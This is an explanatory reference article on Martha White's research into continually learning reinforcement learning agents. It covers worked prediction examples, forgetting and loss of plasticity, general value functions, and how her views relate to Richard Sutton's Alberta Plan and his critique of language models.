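# Martha White on continually learning agents and general intelligence

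## Who is Martha White, and what is a continually learning agent?

Martha White is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. She works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns which actions bring the most reward by trying them and observing the results. Her main interest is in continually learning agents, which keep learning after people have put them to use. For most AI systems, a developer instead trains a model, stops the training and releases the result. White and her colleagues argue that many real settings need agents that keep learning, and some of them, most prominently Richard Sutton, connect continual learning to general intelligence, the ability to learn and achieve goals across a wide range of situations.

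### White's career

White earned her first degrees, in mathematics and computing science, at Alberta in 2008. According to Disruption Magazine's *Martha White*, she became interested in the work of Michael Bowling, a professor there, as an undergraduate, and a conversation with him drew her to machine learning. Bowling and Dale Schuurmans then supervised her doctorate, which she finished in December 2014. According to White's *Curriculum vitae*, she then spent two years at Indiana University Bloomington, returned to Alberta as an assistant professor in 2017 and became an associate professor in 2020. Her co-authors include Bowling and Sutton, who wrote the Alberta Plan, a 2022 research plan for continually learning agents, with Patrick Pilarski.

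She is also a Fellow of Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. According to Amii's profile *Martha White*, her primary goal is to develop techniques for "adaptive autonomous agents learning on streams of data". An agent learning on a stream gets its experience one piece at a time, in the order things happen, and has to act while that experience is still arriving.

Many people know White as a teacher. Pascoe (2019) reported in *Meeting society's AI learning needs* that in July 2019 the university and the online platform Coursera launched a reinforcement learning course taught by White and her husband, Adam White, a fellow Alberta researcher. The course has four parts and ends with a project in which students build a complete system. White says it has had more than 80,000 registrations.

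The Whites also founded RL Core Technologies, now spelled RLCore, with Alden Christianson. Amii (2024) dates the founding to 2023, but the company gives October 2024. White was chief executive at first and chief technology officer by June 2026. The company's software adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and aeration at water and wastewater plants. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, White points out that operators don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes, which the software can do. Operators can return to manual control at any time.

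### Observation, action, reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action at each time step. The action affects the world, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures how well things are going. At a water plant, the observation might be a set of sensor readings and the action a dosing rate. The reward might fall as the plant uses more chemicals, and fall steeply if the water drops below standard.

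*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which both Whites co-wrote, presents a very small world built around this loop. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid where mushrooms grow, and it sees only nearby squares. Some mushrooms give a high reward, some a low one, and poisonous ones a negative one. Eaten mushrooms grow back, in the same place or somewhere else. The experimenter can also make the value of a type of mushroom change over time, so that a habit that brought rewards early in the agent's life stops doing so later.

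The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A continually learning agent and an ordinary one can have the same network and the same starting weights, but they differ in what happens to the weights afterwards.

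*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025), which White also co-authored, states the difference formally. The agent's history, *h*ₜ, is everything it has done and observed up to time *t*. A learning rule σ assigns a policy to every history, so the policy at time *t* is πₜ = σ(*h*ₜ). In the traditional setting, there is a time after which σ returns the same policy whatever happens next, but in continual learning there is no such time. Elelimy and colleagues conclude that there is then "no difference between training and testing", since everything up to the present is training and the future is the test.

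The traditional arrangement has a convenient name, train-then-fix, from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*. White is not an author of that paper, though she supervised the master's degrees of Roice and Mesbahi. Their examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a policy that its developers had trained beforehand and then held fixed. When the world drifts away from what such a system learned, its performance sinks until somebody notices and retrains it, and then it starts to sink again. Behdin and colleagues list four reasons for the drift:

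- the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender system shifts its users' tastes;
- the surroundings change by themselves, with the seasons or with wear on equipment;
- people change the goal;
- situations turn up that no finite training phase had covered.

A fixed policy can still be right for some tasks. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program whose makers have provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the term to the problem rather than the agent, defining it as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning". Whether a task belongs to that setting depends on the task and on how much the agent can represent and compute.

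A continual learner can start with existing data. RLCore's software first learns from a year or two of a plant's records, then keeps adjusting as new sensor readings come in, with no final training phase.

### A worked example

An example invented for this reference, not taken from White, shows why continual learning matters. It covers only prediction, with no actions or rewards. A reading at a water plant has stayed at 10 for a long time, and two predictors have learned to expect 10. The reading then changes to 14 and stays there. The fixed predictor keeps predicting 10. The learner moves its prediction halfway towards each new reading.

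| Step | Reading | Fixed prediction | Squared error | Learner's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 13.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 64 | | 21.25 |

The learner does no better than the fixed predictor on the first step, because it had no sign that the quantity would change, but its error then shrinks quickly. The fixed predictor's error does not shrink while the quantity remains at 14.

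Now suppose the quantity stays at 10 but the sensor is noisy, with readings of 12, 8, 12 and 8. The fixed predictor is off by 2 each time, for a total squared error of 16. The learner predicts 10, 11, 9.5 and 10.75, because it treats each sensor error as a real change in the plant, and its total is about 26.8. The learner also does worse in the long run whenever the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Its prediction then includes a weighted sum of old noise, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The squares of those weights add up to ⅓, so its average squared error is a third larger than that of a fixed predictor that predicts the correct value.

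A more cautious learner could move only a tenth of the way each time. This would cut the penalty for noise from a third to about 5%, but raise the total error over the four steps after the jump to 14 from 21.25 to about 48. The best step size depends on how often the world changes compared with how noisy the readings are, which an agent usually does not know in advance. A learner whose step size shrinks to zero becomes a fixed predictor. Behdin and colleagues contrast that case with a method Sutton published in 1992, which adjusts the step size from experience and so never settles into a fixed predictor.

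### How language models learn, and when they stop

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in stages on very large amounts of text. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and usually add one or more stages of reinforcement learning, where the reward reflects people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this sequence and notes that developers keep revising their models in successive versions after release.

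So language models do learn from reward, but mostly before anyone uses them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that developers freeze the weights before release. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each exchange with a user. One exception is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and learns from how they respond. Behdin and colleagues put its cycle of release and data collection at one and a half to two hours.

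A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour through in-context adaptation, because its output depends on both its weights and its context, the text it has to work from at that moment. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and questioned a small language model about them. Under lenient marking, the model got 4% of the questions right unaided and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. Without that fact in the prompt, the model is back at 4%, because its weights have not changed. An agent that saves notes and rereads them the next day extends this adaptation over a longer period, still without changing its weights.

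Keeping records of earlier attempts in an agent's context can be remarkably effective. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of 9 billion parameters on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The agent worked through the tasks in each environment one after another, and was scored on each task before it could learn from it. With no carry-over between tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. With records of its earlier attempts in the context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time under the best policy for choosing which records to keep. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning as well raised this to 51.6%. Judging by the logs, that small further gain seems to come from a useful change in behavior. Agents that relied on context alone often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and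 the weight updates partly restored the habit.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), by contrast, argues that adapting in context is quick and takes little compute but usually cannot match the results of updating parameters. This may not conflict with the findings of Mirtaheri and colleagues, who used streams of only 21 to 44 tasks, since a short stream probably favours the faster method. The limits of context would matter more over a longer stream, because context holds a limited amount of text, old and new experience have to share that space, and the model has to process all of it again each time.

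The formal definition can be read as either including or excluding in-context adaptation as continual learning. If the saved text is part of the agent's state, the policy is a fixed rule for responding to states, and the agent has learned nothing in the sense of Elelimy and colleagues. If the text is part of the policy, every new note changes the policy. Behdin and colleagues accept that the second reading is possible in principle, but leave open whether a finite context can support exploration and whether it lets an agent work out which of its past actions led to a later reward.

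### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A system with frozen weights cannot lose what it knows. One that keeps changing its weights can, and it faces two main difficulties.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data. The predictor in the example above held a single number, so moving it from 10 to 14 affected nothing else. In a network, each weight contributes to many answers, and a change that suits the new data can make old answers wrong. O'Neill and colleagues measured this by training twenty invented facts into a model's weights one at a time, then asking about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training only repeated each fact in two formats, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact. A further experiment showed that whether an earlier fact survived depended on how the researchers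 trained the later facts, while how they had trained the earlier fact made no clear difference.

Models can retain some of what they seem to have forgotten. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, O'Neill and colleagues found that a median of 69% of the original boost to that fact's likelihood remained. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back abilities that seemed lost. This is little help to someone who needs the right answer now, but it suggests that part of the damage can be repaired.

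Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues isolated it with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The old pairs did not come back, so forgetting could not lower the score, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks got up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a far simpler model.

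Learning can fail even when the world doesn't change. In another of their experiments, a simulated ant learned to walk on ground with constant friction, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

Dohare and colleagues also found remedies. Penalizing large weights helped in many cases. Their own method, continual backpropagation, worked better. At each step it resets a tiny share of the least-used units to fresh random values, and networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. All the networks they tested were small compared with language models. The researchers wrote that a single training run of a language model already cost too much to allow a similar systematic study.

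## Has White said that continual learning is the road to general intelligence?

White has not said so in any of the talks, interviews and remarks covered here. She has argued for years that agents should keep learning, but in these statements she neither ranks continual learning above large language models as a route to general intelligence nor comments on language models directly. She comes closest in a 2018 report written with nine other researchers. When she speaks for herself, her reasons for continual learning are mostly practical: conditions change, and an agent is more useful if it can adapt to them and to the people it works with. Much of the written record consists of titles, abstracts and summaries by event organizers, so some of the wording may not be hers.

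### Early talks and the Barbados report

One of the earliest statements is an undated video interview with RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute. RBC Borealis introduces White as an assistant professor at Alberta, which places the interview between 2017 and 2020. She discusses why people wrongly group reinforcement learning with robots, and the value of learning representations incrementally. A representation is the set of features that a network computes from its raw input. Learning it incrementally means adjusting those features as each piece of experience arrives, without waiting for a complete dataset.

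According to Amii, White believes that representation learning for reinforcement learning is one of the biggest scientific hurdles for AI. This belief is not specific to continual learning, because a developer who trains a model once and freezes it also needs good representations.

In February 2018 White gave a talk at a reinforcement learning workshop in Barbados. A week of discussions on the island that month led to a short report by Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018), *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*. White is the fourth of its ten authors. They begin by saying that they want to make progress toward artificial general intelligence, by which they mean general-purpose agents that learn on their own to act competently in complex environments. They then describe the environments they have in mind:

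- the world is far larger than the agent can visit;
- observations are richer than the agent can store;
- the reward gives little information about progress;
- the workings of the world, and what it rewards, may change;
- the agent has one uninterrupted life and nobody resets it;
- some choices permanently close off possible futures.

Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that such environments "will require agents that flexibly learn to predict and control their data stream". This comes close to saying that general intelligence needs continual learning, but that conclusion also requires the premise that a generally intelligent agent must cope with such environments. The report's opening suggests that they believed this premise, though they don't argue for it.

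Their most interesting reason, given in a footnote, is that a vast world can seem to be changing even when it isn't, if the agent has limited resources. For example, if a robot had room in its memory for the layout of only one building, its knowledge would be out of date every time it entered another, although no building had changed. It would have to keep learning for as long as it kept moving between buildings. How far this applies to other agents depends on the gap between what they can store and what they will encounter, which a larger memory narrows.

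A limited agent also has to decide what to give up. Schaul and colleagues point out that it may be unable to tell a permanent change from a recurring one. At a water plant, for instance, muddy spring meltwater might look like a lasting change to an agent in its first year. If the agent overwrites what it knew about winter, it will have to relearn it in December.

The report is a research outline and contains no experiment to test the main hypothesis. It was written four years before ChatGPT and makes no comparison with language models. It is also unclear how much of the framing is White's. The authors thank Sutton and David Silver, another reinforcement learning researcher, for inspiring and shaping the discussions.

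They issued the report for a workshop on continual learning at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in Montreal that December. White gave an invited talk there titled "Another Laundry List for Continual Learning", presumably a joke about the Barbados list. The workshop's organizers used the strongest language about continual learning, calling it "a fundamental step towards artificial intelligence" in NeurIPS's *Continual Learning Workshop* (2018).

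The advertising for Amii's *Reinforcement Learning Specialization*, an online course that White teaches with Adam White, uses similar language. It opens with the claim that "harnessing the full potential of artificial intelligence requires adaptive learning systems". The advertising is unsigned and the course covers reinforcement learning in general, so it would be a stretch to quote this as White's view of general intelligence.

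White sounded more curious about AI than inclined to make predictions when the student newspaper The Gateway interviewed her about an award she had won in 2020. In the article, *U of A computer scientist considered one of the top 10 AI*, she said that AI hooks people who think a lot about "how humans learn, and how to get computers to learn". She described the aim of reinforcement learning as bringing statistical techniques to decision making.

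### Many subtasks from one stream

White made a fuller argument of her own in *Developing Reinforcement Learning Agents that Learn Many Subtasks*, a talk at the University of Waterloo on February 3, 2022. In the abstract, she starts from the claim that agents in complex environments "must accumulate knowledge about the environment to continually improve". Her examples of this knowledge are dynamics models, which predict how the world will respond to an action; options, which are skills, or policies for reaching subgoals; and general value functions, which are long-term predictions. White treats learning each of these as a subtask, and wants the agent to work on all of them in parallel from its single stream of experience. The subtasks are meant to help with the main task, which is still to collect reward.

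General value functions extend an older idea. An ordinary value function predicts the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A general value function does the same for any signal the agent can measure:

*v*(*s*) = E[*C*ₜ₊₁ + γ*C*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*C*ₜ₊₃ + … | *S*ₜ = *s*, π]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *C* is the chosen signal, π is the policy, or way of acting, that the prediction assumes, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how far ahead the prediction extends, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Some versions let γ vary with the state, so a prediction can stop at an event such as a tank filling up.

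Suppose an agent at a water treatment plant predicts how much of a chemical the plant will use if the dose stays the same. The signal is the kilograms used at each step, the policy is "keep the dose", and γ is 0.9. If the plant uses 2 kilograms at every step, the correct value is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which adds up to 20.

The agent can improve this prediction without waiting for the whole future. Suppose the agent predicts 20, the plant then uses 3 kilograms, and the agent predicts 21 from the new state. Its revised estimate for the earlier state is 3 + 0.9 × 21 = 21.9. If it moves a tenth of the way towards that figure, its prediction rises from 20 to 20.19. This method, temporal-difference learning, suits an agent on a stream because every new reading lets it check its predictions. Schaul and colleagues favor predictive questions for much the same reason, since the agent can verify its own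 answers.

By changing the signal, the policy and the discount, a designer can express very different questions in the same form.

| Question | Signal | Way of acting | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward is coming? | Reward | The agent's current policy | 0.9 |
| How much chemical will the plant use at this dose? | Kilograms used | Keep the dose | 0.9 |
| What reward will follow this action? | Reward | Take the action now | 0 |
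| Will the sensor read above 5 after this action? | 1 if it does, otherwise 0 | Take the action now | 0 |

When γ is 0, only the next step counts, so the last two questions are parts of a one-step model of the world. Schaul and colleagues also point out that the models agents traditionally use for planning are special cases of general value functions. To learn a skill, the agent searches for the policy that maximizes some signal, whereas to make a prediction, it takes the policy as given.

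Learning about many policies at once is difficult because the agent can follow only one at a time, so it has to learn about the others "off-policy", from steps chosen by a different policy. Suppose it keeps the dose unchanged on a random quarter of steps and has to estimate what would happen if it always did so. A standard correction ignores the steps on which the dose changed, since they don't show this directly, and counts each of the others 1/0.25 = 4 times. If a method corrects for three steps in a row, it multiplies the weights, so a run of three unchanged steps counts 4³ = 64 times. A few of these rare runs can then outweigh everything else the agent has learned. In her abstract, White asks how an agent can learn off-policy and remain stable. She had told The Gateway about a similar problem, in which widely used algorithms produce estimates that keep growing, and some of her own algorithms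 are attempts to fix it.

An agent that never keeps the dose steady gets no direct evidence about what would happen if it did. It therefore has to take some actions in order to learn from them, which can reduce its reward and, at a real plant, involves some risk. White proposes directed exploration, where the agent seeks out experience useful for learning its subtasks. The Barbados report explains that this is hard to do over a single life in a vast world because the agent can't try everything and a fatal mistake ends its learning. Schaul and colleagues suggest giving agents drives besides reward, such as a preference for situations in which their predictions are improving.

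The largest gap in the plan is how to choose the questions. A person chose the ones in the table, but White wants agents to discover useful subtasks for themselves. Schaul and colleagues say an agent can either learn to predict the signals it receives or start from a need and look for questions whose answers would help meet it. Either way, it needs a way to judge whether a question is worth asking, possibly before it knows how to answer it. They think an agent that could predict anything it chose would have most of the knowledge it needs to act well. No real agent has room for every prediction, so it matters a great deal which ones it picks.

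White's opening claim is close to true by definition, since an agent that stops gaining knowledge about its environment will eventually stop getting better at acting in it. Her account of how agents should gain that knowledge is more debatable. The design she describes is plausible for a general agent, because the same predictions and skills could serve many goals. But White's stated goal is more reward, and her argument would apply equally to an agent that started as a pretrained language model.

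### Supportive AI

In May 2022 White opened AI Week, a conference in Edmonton, with a keynote called "Reinforcement Learning: The Next Big Thing in AI". Shortly beforehand she told Disruption Magazine that "reinforcement learning in the real world is coming". She compared it to machine learning, which had gone from rare to everywhere within a few years. She also named two obstacles. The algorithms often need a lot of experience to learn a task, and they need to become stable enough to keep taking in new information over long periods.

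The keynote's title is the boldest claim among her talks, but her reason for it was fairly modest. According to Amii's *The Future of AI and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), White thinks of AI as a way to support people and make them more effective. People make the important higher-level decisions, while the AI handles lower-level ones and makes sense of complex information. In Amii's example, a robot assesses a patient's information and recommends options to a doctor, who chooses a treatment after considering the patient's circumstances and preferences. To work this way, an AI must adapt to the person it works with and complement their skills. White argued that reinforcement learning can do both.

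The need to adapt is a good reason for an agent to keep learning after release. Two doctors may want different things from the same assistant, and one doctor's habits may change over the years. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep adapting. AlphaGo, for example, played with a fixed policy. White's argument therefore depends on agents that continue to learn, and Amii lists the advantages of such agents among the keynote's topics. However, an assistant might also adapt to a doctor through saved notes alone.

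Whether the assistant learns to complement someone's skills is a separate question that depends heavily on the reward. If it earns reward for agreeing with the doctor, it will learn to copy the doctor's judgment, including the mistakes. To complement the doctor, it would need a reward tied to something the doctor also cares about, such as how patients fare.

None of this requires general intelligence. An assistant could be very good at sorting through medical records for one doctor and be unable to do anything else. In a keynote that same week, Sutton proposed a much more ambitious goal. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), he urged Alberta to aim to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence.

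### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the keynote, with no obvious effect on what White said in public. In March 2023 she gave her talk on subtasks again, at Apple. That October, Vollick (2023) profiled her in *Martha White, Amii* for CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that helps fund her work. In the profile, White summed up her research as a question: "how do I bring reinforcement learning into the real world?"

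Vollick adds that White was exploring how to use large sets of past operating data to help agents learn faster and become more robust. White supports continual learning but has no objection to training an agent on stored data before it starts work, and she was giving talks on the subject as early as July 2021. She disagrees with train-then-fix because it stops the agent from learning after that initial training.

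Her talks became more applied. White's published curriculum vitae lists 13 talks between March 2023 and April 2025. Four of the titles mention water treatment or water systems, which no earlier title on the list does, and none of the 13 mentions language models. The dates don't fit a retreat to practical problems after language models took over the field, because White had already won a $536,700 grant in 2018 to optimize water treatment with reinforcement learning. By 2023 she had a paper on the subject to present and was running a new company, by Amii's dating.

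White's description of her research has changed little, though she has added a purpose for continual learning. In her biography for the Waterloo talk, her focus was on agents "continually learning on streams of data", and she singled out representation learning as a priority. In a University of Alberta biography from 2024 or later, it is on algorithms that "learn to adapt continually, with a focus on more sustainable systems".

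White also continued to discuss her technical interests. She appeared on a podcast in March 2024, and the hosts' description in Computing Up (2024) mentions both the control of a real water treatment plant and "the power of sparse representations". In a sparse representation, only a few features are active for any given input. This can reduce forgetting in a continual learner, because an update for one situation mostly doesn't change the features that matter in others. That August she discussed the treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, and the lessons of running a start-up on Amii's podcast, as described in Amii's *Martha White on AI-Powered Water Systems* (2024).

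In November 2025 White joined a panel on AI in science at the University of Alberta. Amii (2025) reported her saying that industrial plants have had automation for years, and that AI adds the ability to respond to feedback and adjust when conditions change. Asked whether AI might replace human scientists completely, she replied, "I think that idea is very rare." She said that scientists work as a team, and that AI usually empowers people to do things they couldn't do before. She described much the same relationship in her 2022 keynote, with a doctor instead of scientists. Her answer on the panel is one of her few comments on how far AI might go, and she didn't mention continual learning or language models in it. In Amii's account of the day, the criticism of language models came from Sutton, who gave the closing keynote.

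White's publications include a 2020 paper on how closely an LSTM, an older type of neural network, resembles the brain in how it handles unusual language. But most of her recent work concerns reinforcement learning, including her 2025 paper with Elelimy on the foundations of continual learning and the mushroom-gathering test in *Forager* (2026).

The explicit claims about language models and intelligence come from people around her. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about why AI models stop learning, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to build continually learning agents, did his master's degree under White. She may well agree with them. Her signing of the Barbados report suggests at least some sympathy with the idea that general agents must keep learning. But she signed it in 2018, and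 Sutton's and Javed's views don't establish what she thinks of language models now.

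## How does her position relate to Sutton's views and the Alberta Plan?

White shares much of Sutton's technical program, but she is not an author of the Alberta Plan and has made no known statement for or against it. She and Sutton both want agents that learn from a single stream of experience, make many predictions about it and build skills from it. They differ more in their goals, since Sutton wants to understand intelligence, while White mostly wants reinforcement learning to work in places like water treatment plants.

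### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, aim to understand and create long-lived agents that predict and control their input signals in a world far more complex than themselves. They wrote it as a plan for the next five to ten years and set immediate applications aside. In Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton calls it "a direct run at this great prize", by which he means understanding intelligence. The plan has four commitments:

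- The agent learns from ordinary experience (its observations, actions and rewards), with no special training sets or human help, because human input doesn't scale with computing power.
- The same algorithms run at every time step. The authors call this temporal uniformity.
- Computing power is always limited, so a quick action is sometimes better than a good one that takes too long to find.
- The environment may contain other agents, including people whom the agent can assist.

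Temporal uniformity is designed to rule out training an agent and then freezing it. Sutton and colleagues describe the principle as partly a discipline they impose on themselves, and they accept that some situations may call for exceptions. They don't derive it from a proof that agents must keep learning.

The Alberta Plan's basic agent has four parts. Perception summarizes the stream of observations into the agent's state. Policies choose actions, value functions predict how well things will go, and a transition model predicts what will follow an action. The agent also plans in the background, using the model to imagine outcomes and adjusting its policies and value functions based on them.

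The authors build up to a complete agent in twelve steps, though they expect people to work on them out of order:

- **Steps 1–2:** learn continually from examples with given features, then find new features.
- **Steps 3–4:** do the same for general value functions, then for choosing actions.
- **Steps 5–7:** extend prediction, control and planning to average reward per step, which suits a life without episodes.
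- **Steps 8–9:** combine these in a first prototype, then improve how it explores and how it chooses what to plan about.
- **Steps 10–11:** add subtasks and skills, then let the agent keep replacing the less useful ones.
- **Step 12:** use the agent to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent.

Step 1 may look modest, but Sutton expects a lot from it. The water-plant predictor described earlier had one step size, which somebody had to choose. Here every weight *w*ᵢ has its own step size αᵢ, and the agent learns those too:

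new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + αᵢ × (target − prediction) × *x*ᵢ

Suppose a model predicts chemical use from two inputs, the cloudiness of the water and the day of the week. If cloudiness matters and its effect drifts, its weight needs a large step size. The day of the week is irrelevant, so its weight should hardly move. With one shared step size, every prediction error would change both weights. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with a separate step size for each weight and a steady supply of new random units, because most weights would have tiny step sizes and a new example would barely change them. He and Javed hope to show this over the next couple of years.

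In step 10, the agent turns its most useful features into subtasks. If "the reservoir is full" is such a feature, the agent learns a skill for filling the reservoir without giving up too much reward. It then learns a model of the skill's effects and plans with "fill the reservoir" as a single move. Step 11, called Oak, adds feedback from planning. If the model never helps with planning, the agent deletes it, along with the skill and the subtask, and tries another feature.

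### White's links to the plan

White described the same ingredients as the Alberta Plan (general value functions, skills and models, all learned from one stream) in her Waterloo talk in February 2022, six months before the plan first appeared. Her talk left open how an agent can find useful subtasks for itself. Oak offers an answer, though it is provisional because Sutton and colleagues say the plan's last steps are the least concrete.

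This overlap doesn't show who influenced whom, because Sutton and others had published on general value functions in 2011. The plan cites three papers co-written by Adam White and none by Martha White. Still, she has close links to its authors. Bowling supervised her doctorate and later wrote with her on the foundations of continual learning. She and Sutton have co-written papers, including work on off-policy learning. An older biography, Riseupp's *Innovator in Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Algorithms*, lists her as director of the university's Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab, which Sutton founded. Her former master's student Khurram Javed went on to do his doctorate with Sutton.

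White's applied work departs from the plan in one respect, because RLCore's software has a special training period on stored plant records. These records are close to what Sutton and colleagues mean by ordinary experience, since they show what a plant did and what happened next. The AI that supports people, as White described it in 2022, resembles step 12 of the plan, but she treats such support as a main purpose, while the plan leaves it until last.

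### Sutton's case against language models

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that predicting the next word isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. He adds that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and that a model in ordinary use gets no feedback showing that its output was wrong. A reinforcement learner gets this feedback through its reward.

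Sutton makes a similar argument about knowledge. He says a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. Patel objects that a model can predict a user's reply when asked. Sutton answers that a different reply wouldn't surprise the model in the sense that matters, because the model wouldn't adjust. This is true of the model's weights, but its behavior can change a great deal when new text enters its context.

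The argument about goals is weakest for models also trained with reinforcement learning. Patel points out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton accepts that such a model has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. He considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. His objection therefore narrows to problems where nobody can write down the rules or check the answer automatically.

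Patel also asks why an agent couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton sees nothing wrong with this in principle. In practice, he says, researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it, and methods that scale better with computation overtake them. He called this pattern "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. The pattern is some reason to expect the same again, but not a very strong one. Answering a different question later in the interview, Sutton himself says that a lesson from 70 years of history needn't hold for the next 70.

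Patel and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Patel argues that imitation is essential to human culture because nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepts this example but calls such learning a small addition to prediction and trial-and-error learning, which people share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

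In his talk on the "Era of Experience", based on a paper with David Silver, Sutton argues that AI is near the end of an era of human data. According to Amii's account of the November 2025 version, he said that systems limited to human data and human ways of reasoning can't go beyond human knowledge. This is a reasonable worry about imitation, but it applies much less to a language model that makes its own attempts at a problem and learns from an automatic check, because the results of those attempts are new data.

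By 2026 Sutton and Javed were presenting a narrower objection to language models, which was that they stop learning after pre-training. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the models are "an amazing scientific breakthrough", and Javed said developers could do as much pre-training as they liked. Their position is close to White's practice of starting with stored data and continuing to learn. But Javed doubts that developers could switch on continual learning in an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it could learn its step sizes along with its knowledge.

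### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton presented a fuller version of Oak, now spelled OaK, in 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent never stops creating new abstractions. Sutton offers OaK as a vision of how superintelligence could arise from an agent's experience.

Some researchers were unconvinced by Sutton's lecture at a reinforcement learning conference in Edmonton. On the podcast TalkRL, recorded outside the hall, Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton had warned against building structure into agents and then proposed so much of it. Beck thought that a network with memory, trained on enough tasks, would learn to plan without such help, much as language models had learned to learn in context. He also saw a tension in Sutton's wish for agents that learn how to learn, because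 becoming good at learning before release takes a lot of training, which looks rather like the pre-training Sutton criticizes. Another guest, Alex Goldie, shared Beck's doubts about the structure but said Sutton would never be wrong that continual improvement requires learning from experience.

Sutton has tried to pursue this work through several organizations. After DeepMind closed its Alberta office, he planned a non-profit called OpenMind Research to carry out the Alberta Plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). Cole reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) that Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with today's memory hardware,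 but he hopes to see it in five to ten years.

### Does a big world require endless learning?

Sutton's underlying reason for continual learning is the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it at an Alberta seminar in March 2023, according to Amii (2023), and published it with Sutton in 2024. They argue that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. This is partly because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't each hold a complete model of the other. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) also uses the idea of a small agent in a big world to motivate continual learning.

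But a large world isn't enough to show that the best agent never stops learning. In another invented example, a town has a million buildings, each with a sensor whose reading is fixed at either 10 or 14, with equal chance. A predictor that can store only one number can't represent the town. If that number must stay fixed, the best choice is 12, which gives a squared error of 4. A learner instead predicts the last reading it saw. If it moves to a random building at every step, it is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is 8. If it spends 100 steps in each building, it can be wrong only on arrival, and the average falls to 8/100 = 0.08.

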